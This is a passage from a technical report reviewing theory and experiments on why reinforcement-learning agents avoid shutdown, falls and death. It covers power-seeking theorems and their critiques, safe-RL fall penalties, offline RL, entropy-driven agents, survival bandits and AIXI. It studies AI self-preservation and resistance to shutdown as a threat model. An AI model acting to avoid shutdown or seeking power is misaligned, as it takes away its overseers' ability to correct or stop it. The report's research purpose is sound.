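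Suppose an agent can stay forever in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. If the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, it will go to the state with the highest reward, because rewards collected on the way don't affect that average. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent chooses shutdown a quarter of the time and avoids it otherwise. With 100 such states, it would choose shutdown only 1% of the time.

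Subtracting 2 from every reward changes none of this, because shutdown's reward falls with the others. The sign of the other three rewards would matter again if shutdown's reward were fixed at 0. If those three were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, shutdown would be best one time in eight, when all three were negative, and if they were always negative, it would always be best.

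The theorem can be stated without random draws, by taking any reward function and counting the ways to rearrange its rewards among the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified Pac-Man in which the player either dies to a ghost straight away or survives to reach a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so most arrangements favour survival. Turner and colleagues prove that, for an agent maximising average reward in a finite environment, the arrangements favouring a given absorbing state never outnumber those favouring all the alternatives combined, provided there is at least one other state where the agent can stay.

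They connect this result with power, which they define as an agent's average ability to achieve different goals from a given state:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest return available from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that is shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Avoiding shutdown therefore preserves power in this sense. But more power isn't always better for a particular goal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

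The count also depends on how the world is divided into states. In Turner and colleagues' model of the full Pac-Man game, each "game over" screen shows the final position, so dying in different places leads to different end states. Some of the options a player keeps open by surviving are therefore later deaths. The theorem shows that most reward functions favour avoiding this particular death, but not that they favour surviving for good.

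### What the argument assumes

Turner and colleagues' main result on shutdown applies to an agent that observes a finite world completely, acts optimally and maximises its average reward. It doesn't cover an agent that discounts the future. If the discount factor is 0, only the next reward matters, so having more options later is worth nothing. Turner and colleagues also have results for every discount factor, but these require symmetries that few environments have. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects more broadly that this kind of theorem relies on substantial assumptions about the choices the agent faces and assumes that the agent maximises a sum of rewards over time.

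Turner and Tadepalli relax the requirement that the agent acts optimally. They instead require its decisions to be *retargetable*, meaning that rearranging its rewards or other settings can move it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to death can be rearranged into n different settings that lead to survival, with no survival setting counted twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The retargetability condition covers some agents that learn by trial and error and some that choose at random. It excludes agents that always do the same thing and agents that aren't capable enough to reach different outcomes. For example, DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, could not find its way out of the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change in its rewards could get it to another room.

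A bigger problem is that designers don't pick rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the theorems describe tendencies across many possible goals and establish nothing about any particular agent. Training may also produce an agent that doesn't maximise its reward at all, as Turner has argued.

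Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops the objection. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two values were swapped, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of arrangements of values that favour a crime, but doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to accept shutdown isn't necessarily lucky to have done so, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it resist.

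Thorstad also shows that counting states can support the opposite conclusion. In this example, "Dreamland" replaces the single shutdown state. It is a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If the agent can stay in six states in Dreamland and three elsewhere, the same reasoning makes Dreamland the best place in six out of nine random draws. Perhaps most agents would go there, in which case designers have an easy solution. More plausibly, a capable agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and give them similar values. Counting them would then be little help in predicting where the agent will go, and the same may be true of counting the states outside shutdown.

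This is a strong objection to treating the fractions as forecasts. It doesn't affect the more modest argument about Omohundro's chess robot, which starts from one definite goal and doesn't rely on such fractions. Thorstad is also arguing mainly against a much stronger claim, that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and he points out that avoiding shutdown doesn't imply seeking that much power.

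### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reply to the objection that trained goals are not random draws. They consider only goals compatible with training, which are those for which everything the agent did in training was optimal. Several goals can be compatible with the same training. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent could have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

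Suppose the agent enters a situation unlike any in its training, where one option is to shut down. The training data do not constrain the rewards of states the agent has never visited, so those rewards can be swapped and the goal will still be compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar use this to show that most compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

The proof relies on the fact that an agent can return to some states repeatedly but can enter shutdown, and collect its reward, only once. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 5 and another state gives 1, and the agent can visit that other state often enough to collect three times its reward after discounting. Shutdown is then worth 5 and staying on is worth 3, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 1 and staying on worth 15, so the agent stays on. With n such states, swapping rewards turns each goal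 that favours shutdown into n different goals that favour staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% if n is 9.

Krakovna and Kramar's result depends largely on two of their stated assumptions. One is that rewards are never negative. If shutdown gives a reward of −1 and each visit to the other state gives −2, shutdown is worth −1 and staying on is worth −6. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth −2 and staying on worth −3, so the agent still shuts down. Because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once in this model, the sign of the rewards matters, as it does in survival bias.

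The other assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible ones. Krakovna and Kramar adopt this as a simplification, but Thorstad disputes it. Neural networks generalise from what they have seen, so an agent's values in a new situation will probably resemble its values in similar earlier ones. The proof also requires that the agent never encountered the shutdown state during training. If its operators had often switched it off and it had learned to let them, the training data would constrain the value of shutdown, and the proof could no longer swap that value freely.

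## Experiments on simulated bodies, with and without a reward for staying intact

Researchers can test the theory on simulated robots by changing the reward for staying upright while leaving the world model alone. If predicting a fall were enough to make a robot avoid it, changing the reward should make little difference to how often the robot falls.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) came closest to running this test in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They trained four simulated robots to move forward: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged half-cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. An episode ended when the robot fell over or, for the half-cheetah, when its head touched the ground.

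### Three ways to value a fall

The standard versions of Hopper, the ant and the humanoid pay an *alive bonus*, a constant reward for every step on which the robot is still up. Thomas and colleagues removed it because it would have built the safety goal into the task. What remained was a reward for forward movement, minus a small cost for effort. They then trained three agents that learn their world models in the same way:

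- The plain agent gets only the movement reward. A fall ends the episode and is worth 0.
- The second agent gets the alive bonus back.
- The third agent, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), treats a fall as a state that the robot never leaves and that costs C at every step. A fall is therefore worth −C/(1 − γ).

The world model is a group of neural networks that each predict the next state and reward. A rollout starts from a state the robot actually reached and runs for 10 steps, using a randomly chosen network for each step. The policy and critic learn from nine imagined samples for every real one, so this is background planning.

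All three agents simulate their own bodies, since the state is mostly joint positions and speeds. They don't have to learn what counts as a fall, because the engineers supply a rule for identifying unsafe states.

### How large the penalty has to be

A penalty for falling only helps if the rollout predicts the fall while the agent can still prevent it. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that is driving towards a pedestrian too fast to stop in time. It hasn't hit anyone yet, but every possible action leads to a collision. They call such a state *irrecoverable* and assume that it always leads to an unsafe one within H steps.

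To find a sufficient penalty, they compare the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one. At best, the unsafe action brings the highest reward, r_max, for H steps, and then −C forever:

(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H) / (1 − γ)

At worst, the safe action brings the lowest reward, r_min, forever, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action wins if the first quantity is smaller than the second, which means

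C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Let γ be 0.99 and H be 10, so that γ^H is about 0.904. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the penalty C must be above about 0.106. If they range from 0.5 to 1, the threshold is about −0.447, so no penalty is needed, and the robot would avoid falling even if lying on the ground gave a reward of 0.4 per step. If rewards range from −1 to 0, C must be above about 1.106, because the fall must be worse than a lifetime of the lowest reward. These thresholds show how much correction the same survival bias and termination bias require for each range of rewards.

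The same threshold applies to an alive bonus. Adding C to every reward, including the one that follows a fall, does not change which action is best, but it turns a penalty of C after a fall into a reward of 0 and adds a bonus of C to every step before it. For an agent that plans perfectly, a bonus and a penalty of the same size are therefore equivalent. Hopper's usual bonus is 1. If the reward for forward movement ranged from 0 to 3 per step, the threshold would be 0.32 and the bonus would be large enough. If stumbling backwards could give a reward of -2, the threshold would rise to 2.53 and the bonus would no longer guarantee that the agent avoids falling. SMBPO avoids this problem by recalculating C during training from the highest and lowest rewards so far.

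The guarantee assumes that the model gives a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and that the agent plans for the worst of them. In the experiments, Thomas and colleagues used the average prediction instead, because planning for the worst state made the agent explore too little.

The proof also assumes that the world is deterministic. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension in which an action counts as unsafe if its probability of a fall is at least p, and such an action leads to a fall within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for the penalty C works only if qγ^H is greater than p, but they note that q cannot exceed p, so the condition cannot be met. This is to be expected, because under any fixed penalty a large enough difference in reward can outweigh a small difference in risk, such as that between a 9.9% and a 10.1% chance of a fall.

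### Fewer falls with the same kind of model

Thomas and colleagues ran each agent five times on each body and plotted its return against its total number of falls. The plain agent learned about as quickly as SMBPO but fell more often. Four model-free methods designed for safety had returns similar to or lower than SMBPO's and several times as many falls. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand, a larger value led to substantially fewer falls and slower learning. They published curves rather than totals, and they do not discuss how the agent with the alive bonus did.

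The difference between the plain agent and SMBPO is good evidence against the strong hypothesis. Both agents included their bodies in every rollout and used the same rule to recognise a fall, so SMBPO's extra caution must have come from C. But the plain agent is an imperfect control, because it also had an incentive to avoid falling: after a fall, it could make no more forward movement.

An agent can also learn to fall rarely without a world model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) compared SMBPO on the same four bodies with a model-free agent. That agent learns to predict which actions lead to unsafe states, without simulating the steps in between, and is penalized for the predicted danger. Both agents had high returns and few falls. The model-free agent did better on Hopper and the humanoid and slightly worse on the other two bodies, where it needed more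 examples of unsafe states early in training.

Later agents with world models follow the same pattern. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) used TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model before it acts, as its example of unsafe behaviour because it was the only agent compared that ignored safety costs. SafeDreamer, a version of Dreamer built to avoid such costs, had very few violations but much lower rewards. On the harder tasks it stopped improving, while some model-free agents continued to learn.

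*SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot controllers inside a world model that predicts video. It classes SMBPO as anticipatory but notes that SMBPO's safety signal is written by hand, whereas SafeDojo learns its own from data. In both methods, the safety signal is separate from the prediction of what will happen next.

### Staying upright on the wrong reward

Some agents avoid falls even without a penalty for falling, possibly because they are penalised for unfamiliar situations. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) added a penalty for a world model's uncertainty to the safety costs the model predicts. The weight of this penalty rises when the agent's real costs exceed a limit and falls when they stay below it.

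Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that a penalty of this sort can keep a robot upright even when its reward is wrong. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't try anything out. Li and colleagues replaced the rewards in recordings of Hopper with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They also deleted the moments when the robot fell.

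The table shows how many steps Hopper stayed up, out of a maximum of 1,000, when it learned from recordings using an algorithm called ATAC. A random policy produced one set of recordings and a partly trained policy produced the other.

| Training | Recordings of a random policy | Recordings of a partly trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the recorded episodes) | 22 | 457 |
| Copying the recorded actions | 93 | 541 |
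| True reward | 79 | 808 |
| True reward, falls deleted | 567 | 840 |
| Zero reward, falls deleted | 714 | 1,000 |
| Random reward, falls deleted | 553 | 999 |
| Negated reward, falls deleted | 959 | 998 |

The last row is the most surprising. Hopper's true reward includes the alive bonus, so the negated reward penalizes the robot for every step it stays up. Termination bias should make it fall as soon as possible, but it stayed up almost to the end.

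The explanation begins with *pessimism*. An offline agent can't test actions that are missing from its recordings, so many offline algorithms assume that those actions turn out badly. With a reward of −1 per step and γ at 0.99, staying up forever is worth −100, so an agent that valued a fall at 0 would fall. But the recordings no longer contain any falls, so the agent has no data on actions that lead to one. ATAC's settings allow it to estimate values as low as −200 for such actions, which makes staying up the better option. Wyeth and Hutter's pessimistic version of AIXI reverses its preference in the same way.

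Pessimism helps only if the recordings are favourable. In most of the Hopper recordings, the longest episodes are also the best, because a bad move ends an episode early. Li and colleagues call this *length bias*. It means that an agent looking for a long path through familiar states will find good behaviour. Their half-cheetah data have no such bias, because every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, and there agents trained on the wrong rewards mostly did no better than agents that copied the recordings. Results were also weaker with recordings from a mixture of policies, because these contain many ways to stay among familiar states, some of them poor.

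The table should also be read with some caution. For the random policy, deleting the falls raised the time upright from 79 to 567 steps with the true reward, so much of the gain in that column comes from the deletion. Li and colleagues also chose the degree of pessimism separately for each reward, testing up to four settings and keeping the one that scored best on the true task, so the true reward had some influence on agents that never trained on it. The effect also depends on the algorithm. CQL, trained on recordings of an expert, kept Hopper up for 907 steps with the true reward but only 19 with a reward of zero.

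The agent tries to stay within the data, though Li and colleagues call the effect a "survival instinct". They deleted the falls from the recordings because, if falls had been included as a state that the robot never leaves, the agent could have stayed within the data by falling over.

In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, an episode ends when the arm completes its task, and the algorithm treats the completed state as one where the agent can stay forever. Failed attempts stop after 500 steps, and what would have come next is unknown. Pessimistic agents often learned to finish the task even with random rewards, although longer attempts received more total reward. The same "instinct" that prolongs Hopper's episodes can thus lead an agent to end its episode.

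All of these experiments used model-free algorithms. Li and colleagues prove that the result extends to several offline methods that learn a world model, including MOPO and MOReL, but they did not test this. If the proof holds in practice, a planner that penalises rollouts into unfamiliar states should also keep Hopper upright when trained on a wrong reward. It could do so without ever predicting a fall, because any rollout that strayed from the training data would be assigned a lower value.

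### Agents that keep their options open

An agent can also avoid its ending when it has no task at all. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, built agents whose only objective is to keep their future varied. They measure variety by *entropy*, which is 0 when only one thing can happen and grows as more outcomes become likely. An agent's value is the expected sum

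γ⁰(αH₀ + βS₀) + γ¹(αH₁ + βS₁) + γ²(αH₂ + βS₂) + …

where H is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at each step, S is the entropy of the state that follows, and α and β set their weights.

A dead agent has one action and one state, so both entropies are 0 forever. A living agent that chooses evenly among nine actions has an action entropy of ln 9, or about 2.2. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.99, living this way forever has a value of about 220. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". In this report's terms, that instinct is survival bias, because the framework replaces the reward with a quantity that is never negative.

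Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues discuss a variation that confirms this. The agent could maximise entropy relative to a default policy that chooses evenly among the available actions, rather than entropy itself. This subtracts the logarithm of the number of available actions, so the agent with nine actions now gets 2.2 − 2.2 = 0 per step. They point out that such an agent doesn't prefer states with more available actions. So with β at 0, it has no reason to avoid death either, since living and dying are both worth 0 at best, even though its model of its death is the same as before.

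They tested the original version in several simulated worlds:

- In a grid of four rooms, the agent uses up energy and dies if it runs out. It wandered through all the rooms, but went almost straight to the nearest food when its energy was low.
- In a game of cat and mouse, the mouse lured the cat around an obstacle to get at the food behind it. It went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. An agent with a reward of 1 for every step alive went clockwise 90% of the time.
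- A cart has to balance a pole, and the episode ends if the pole tilts by more than 36 degrees. The entropy agent kept the pole swinging from side to side, while the agent with a reward for being alive held it nearly upright.
- A simulated four-legged robot learned to stay on its feet, walk and sometimes jump, although it had no reward for any of this.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues wanted to compare how varied the agents' behaviour was, so they added random actions to the agents rewarded for being alive until these lived about as long, on average, as the entropy agents. The comparison therefore doesn't show which objective protects an agent better. The entropy agents took more risks in exchange for more varied behaviour.

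Giving weight to the entropy of the next state can shorten an agent's life. In one version of the pole-balancing task, the cart's controls sometimes fail in the right half of the track, which makes the next state harder to predict. The more weight (β) the agent gave to the next state's entropy, the more time it spent there, which in some cases greatly reduced its life expectancy. By contrast, when the noise in one half of its world became strong enough, the four-legged robot avoided that half because it might fall.

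*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the principle as reversing the usual view of reward. Food and other rewards matter because they let the agent go on living and exploring. Staying alive is only a means to varied behaviour, so the agent's avoidance of harm is instrumental. This avoidance also doesn't depend on learned rollouts. In the smaller worlds, the researchers calculated the best policy from the known rules, and the four-legged robot learned with a model-free method.

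### A budget that can run out

In the experiments so far, a stronger reason to value the future made agents more careful. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* that the prospect of having to stop can also make an agent reckless. They study the *survival bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between gambles that raise or lower its budget, and has to stop when the budget reaches 0.

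In one example, a silver coin always pays 1, and a gold coin wins or loses 10 with equal probability. Silver is better on average, since gold's average payoff is 0. But an agent with a budget of 1 can't lose more than 1. If it has one round left, gold leaves it with 11 or nothing, which is 5.5 on average, while silver leaves it with 2.

With three rounds left, the best plan that starts with gold ends with 6.875 on average and the best plan that starts with silver ends with 6.5, so the agent chooses gold. With ten rounds left, choosing silver every time ends with 11. Choosing gold once and silver afterwards ends with 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 10, so the agent chooses silver.

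Another example shows excessive caution. An assistant answers questions for a user who leaves when their patience runs out. A vague answer always adds 1 to the user's patience. A moderately detailed answer adds 10 with 90% probability and subtracts 20 otherwise. A very detailed answer adds 10 with 95% probability and subtracts 100 otherwise. The moderately detailed answer has the highest expected gain, at 7, compared with 4.5 for the very detailed answer and 1 for the vague one.

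Suppose the user's patience is at 10. If one answer remains, the assistant can't lose more than 10, so the very detailed answer looks best, with an expected gain of 9. If 100 answers remain, the future is worth very roughly 700, and a 10% chance of losing it is an expected loss of about 70, so the assistant gives vague answers until the user's patience is high enough to survive a bad result.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. An agent with a large enough budget maximises its average reward. With a small budget, it tends to favour survival if many rounds remain and to gamble if few do. In all three cases the agent has the same goal and predicts exactly when it will have to stop, so that prediction doesn't determine whether it becomes more careful.

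A penalty like Thomas and colleagues' C stops working when an agent can't lose more than its budget, as in the survival bandit. If the gold coin lost 1,000 instead of 10, an agent with a budget of 1 would still lose only 1. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that penalising a bad outcome is ineffective in such cases, and that the designer has to reward actions that can't lead to it. SMBPO avoids this problem because it keeps applying its penalty forever after the fall, whereas an agent in the survival bandit would already have stopped losing anything.

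They also gave the coin game to five language models of the time, as an illustration rather than a full experiment. Three models that reason at length before answering worked out the consequences of running out of money. They chose gold, the riskier choice, with three rounds to play and silver with ten. Two models without such reasoning chose silver both times, and so did the three reasoning models when instructed to think as little as possible.

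### Taking the body out of the rollouts

These experiments change the agent's reward but not its self-model. The opposite experiment would keep the reward fixed, remove the agent's body from its rollouts and count how often it falls. No study found so far does this, but two humanoid studies from 2026 come close.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain*, trained a humanoid to cross difficult ground with and without a world model. Both versions had the same sensors and rewards. The world model learned to predict the robot's joint readings, its camera's depth images and the reward, and the policy received the model's memory as an extra input. The humanoid crossed gaps in 96.0% of attempts with the model and in none without it. Results were similar on stepping stones and balance beams, but the difference was smaller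 on stairs, where the humanoid succeeded in 94.0% of attempts with the model and 89.9% without it.

The effect is large with the reward held fixed, but it isn't evidence of aversion. Removing the model removed its predictions of the body and the terrain together, along with its memory. The policy never ran rollouts when choosing an action. The experiment measured success at crossing, so a robot that stopped safely in front of the gap would have counted as a failure, just like one that fell in.

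In *ζ₀*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much predicting the body helps, separately from predicting the scene. Their humanoid controllers predict what the robot's camera will see and how 29 of its joints will move over the next 0.6 seconds, then use both predictions to choose actions. Removing the joint predictions lowered the average success rate by 6.4 percentage points for one controller and 2.1 for another. But these controllers learn by imitating human demonstrations and have no reward, and the study measured completed tasks rather than damage or falls. Predicting its own movements may make a robot better at tasks such as opening doors without making it avoid harm.

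Removing the body from a robot's model confounds the experiment, because a robot that can't predict how its own legs will move will plan badly and probably fall more often, regardless of any penalty for falling. One remedy is to keep the body in the model and overwrite only the termination predictor, as one could in *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers*. Another is to train robots with and without a body in their rollouts, once with a penalty for falling and once in a world where falling doesn't reduce reward. The strong hypothesis predicts that robots with a self-model will go out of their way to avoid falls in both cases, while the weak hypothesis predicts that they will do so only when falls are penalized.

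## How an agent learns about harm it has never survived

The simulated robots in those experiments fell many times, and the simulator set them upright after each fall. An agent that exists only once can't try again after a fatal fall. If it trains a predictor of the continue flag on its own history, every step has a flag of 1, because the agent is still running. The predictor therefore learns to output 1 for everything, including a walk off a roof. The agent's rollouts then never include its death, so even a very large penalty for dying would not affect its plans.

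A prediction of death therefore has to come from another source. The agent may have records of earlier episodes that ended, labels from a designer marking some states as unsafe, or experience passed on by others. It may also generalise from lesser damage that it survived. In theory, an agent can also start with the hypothesis that it could die, and this case shows most clearly how survival affects a belief about risk.

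### What survival does to an estimate of risk

AIXI has such hypotheses from the start, because some of the worlds it considers have missing probability. Martin and colleagues pair each risky world with a safe twin, in which each action leads to the same percepts in the same proportions, but the probabilities are scaled up to add to 1. Their Theorem 10 states that each step the agent survives either lowers its belief in the risky world relative to the safe twin or leaves the ratio unchanged.

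Suppose an agent considers only two worlds, one where every step carries a 10% risk of death and one with no risk, and starts by giving each a probability of 1/2. The probability of surviving a step is 0.9 in the risky world and 1 in the safe one, so after the agent survives n steps, the odds of the risky world against the safe one are 0.9ⁿ to 1.

| Steps survived | Belief in the risky world | Predicted risk at the next step |
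|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If continuing is worth 100, the predicted loss from the next step falls from 5 to 0.05, while the true loss in the risky world stays at 10.

The agent's reasoning is sound. If 1,000 agents start in each world, all of them survive 50 steps in the safe world and about 5 do in the risky one, so a survivor that believes it is in the safe world is almost always right. But the survivors in the risky world also become confident that they are safe, because the only evidence that would favour the risky world is an agent's own death, and a dead agent can't learn from it.

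In the long run, AIXI's estimate of the risk tends to 0 in a safe world, as it should (Theorem 9), but it also does so in a risky world, along the history that the agent lives through (Theorem 11). Theorem 11 depends on how AIXI weights its hypotheses, while Theorem 10 only requires that the agent consider both the risky world and its twin. With a constant risk of 10%, an agent will almost certainly die long before its estimate gets close to 0, so the gradual loss of caution in Theorem 10 matters more than the limit.

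Wyeth and Hutter propose that missing probability stands for ignorance instead of death. On that reading, the same calculation is unremarkable, because a hypothesis that failed to predict the next percept loses weight when a percept arrives.

### The cliff that nobody tests

Martin and colleagues also describe an agent that can either stay where it is or jump off a cliff and die. It never jumps. Staying has the same result whether the jump is fatal or harmless, so the agent can't learn which it is by staying. If it starts out 50% sure that the jump is fatal, it is still 50% sure after a million steps. It becomes certain that it will go on living, but only because it will never jump.

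So exposure to a risk gradually removes an agent's aversion to it, while complete avoidance preserves the aversion, even if it is mistaken. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example of an untested belief in a setting without death. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give a reward drops to 1/103. With a discount factor of 0.9, another try is worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the first action. The agent therefore never tries the second action again, even if it starts giving rewards at step 101.

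Requiring the agent to test for harm is worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent must keep trying everything if it is to eventually do as well as possible, from wherever it finds itself, in every world that a computer could simulate. This is because in one of those worlds the next try leads to maximal reward forever. The proof assumes that the true world offers no route to nearly maximal reward forever. If one action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 tries. In the long run, it is certain to be destroyed, unless it becomes so incapacitated that it can no longer do anything that would destroy it. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never settle the question, which he never tested.

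### Recorded endings and designers' labels

Most researchers avoid the problem by letting the agent die many times. If 100 of 1,000 recorded crossings of a bridge ended in a fall, a predictor trained on them can learn that the risk is about 10%. It can still learn from the falls after a long run of safe crossings, as long as the records are kept. The agent's aversion to an ending matches how often that ending happened in training, and it has no aversion to an ending that never happened.

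Even with resets, endings are rare, so *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) gives them extra weight when training termination predictors for Atari games. Resets also help an agent explore. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), a simulated arm that no longer returned to a starting position at regular intervals explored poorly and learned much more slowly or not at all.

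A designer's label, such as Thomas and colleagues' rule for recognising a fall, solves part of the problem, but the agent then comes to avoid whatever the label covers. A robot with such a rule will avoid lying down even when this is harmless, and it will walk into a puddle that shorts its battery if the designer hasn't labelled puddles.

### Why agents return to dangers they once avoided

An agent that has died from a mistake can still repeat it if it forgets. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a toy game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill that rises to the right, and each step takes it left or right by about a hundredth of the hill's width. The reward for each step increases with the player's height, but going over either edge is fatal. DQN, an early deep reinforcement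 learning algorithm, soon learns to stay off the edge. As training continues, it comes to always move right, and falls.

This happens because DQN trains its network on samples of past experience, and once the agent stops falling, falls make up a smaller and smaller share of those samples. The network's value estimates near the edge then drift because few samples correct them. A large penalty for falling doesn't help, since the penalty disappears from the samples along with the falls.

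Lipton and colleagues add a second network, the *fear model*. Whenever the agent reaches a catastrophe, the last few states before it go into a danger memory, and the earlier states of the episode go into a safe memory. The number of states that count as dangerous is the *fear radius*. The fear model trains on equal numbers of examples from both memories, however rare catastrophes have become, and learns to output the probability F that a state is dangerous. The agent then learns from this target:

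y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the agent's estimate of the best return available from there. The *fear factor* λ determines how much the fear counts. (The paper's formula leaves out the discount factor γ.) If the next state ends the episode, the target is r − λ. In Adventure Seeker, λ is 40 and no step gives a reward above 1, so a state with F = 0.5 lowers the target by 20, at least as much as the agent could earn in 20 steps. Prediction and valuation are separate here, so if λ were 0, the fear model would predict just as well but the agent would ignore it.

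With the fear model, every agent stopped falling in Adventure Seeker within 14 runs. Showing DQN its catastrophes more often, without a fear model, brought no improvement. The fear model also did far better than plain DQN in Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task, but only with a large enough fear radius. In unsuccessful runs with a small radius, it signaled danger just five moves before the pole fell, too late to save it, while in successful runs it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5 much earlier. Lipton and colleagues therefore set the radius to 20 states.

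In three Atari games, each lost life counted as a catastrophe. The agent with the fear model scored higher than the agent without it in all three games, and in Asteroids it also died less. In Seaquest it died about as often as the other agent, perhaps because it had found a way to trade lives for points.

Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of fear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters dangerous states with probability at most ε, the average reward falls by at most λε. With ε = 0.01 and the Atari setting of λ = 0.5, the limit is 0.005. With λ = 40, it is 0.4, which is a weak guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1.

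Planning agents forget too, but the forgetting can occur in the actor, which chooses actions, rather than in the world model. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 agents on four small grid-world tasks in a row and kept all their recorded experience. The continue predictor still predicted the endings of old tasks almost perfectly, but the actor had lost much of its skill at one of the tasks. An agent can thus predict an ending correctly while its policy no longer takes that prediction into account.

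Nijjer restored the lost skill by having the actor imitate its own best rollouts, but the first rule for scoring them ignored correct predictions that a rollout had ended. In a task with lava, 99.7% of rollouts ended before their 15 steps were up, and the rule kept adding value from the steps after the ending. As a result, 10% to 38% of the rollouts the actor imitated were walks into lava. The corrected rule weights later rewards by the continue flag, as DreamerV3's return formula does. After the correction, the three agents' pass rates on the lava test rose from 27%, 19% and 42% to 95%, 100% and 67%. These are small worlds with three runs each, but the same mistake could occur in any planner that values its rollouts separately from predicting when they end.

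### Fear from 38 examples

People learn to avoid motorways without being run over, because somebody warns them. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to give an agent such a warning. Their agent sees a simulated pavement through a camera and has to find a goal. The episode ends if the agent enters the street or after 150 steps. Only the goal gives a reward, and an ordinary agent never found it. It therefore expected no reward whether it continued or died, so it had no reason to stay out of the street.

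The warning consists of 38 short sequences in which an agent approaches the street within three actions, and 38 in which it moves elsewhere. A memory network learns to tell the two apart. During training, it compares the agent's last three images with these examples and outputs the probability that the agent is heading for danger. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward. The network recognises an approach that somebody has marked as bad, but it has no rollouts of the street and no concept of dying.

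The table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes. The last column divides the total fear penalty by the episode length.

| Agent | Steps per episode | Fear penalty per episode | Penalty per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 6.2 | 0.05 |
| Fear, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 3.6 | 0.03 |
| Fear, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 9.5 | 0.09 |
| Fear learned from single images | 61 | 29.6 | 0.49 |

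At a threshold of 0.95, only a close match to the examples triggers the penalty. This agent took the most risks and reached the goal most often, though its episodes were shorter than those of the agent without fear. At 0.25, a vague resemblance is enough to trigger the penalty, and in one run the agent retreated to a spot where nothing looked like danger. Sanchez and colleagues compare this with generalised anxiety disorder, in which people come to associate danger with irrelevant features.

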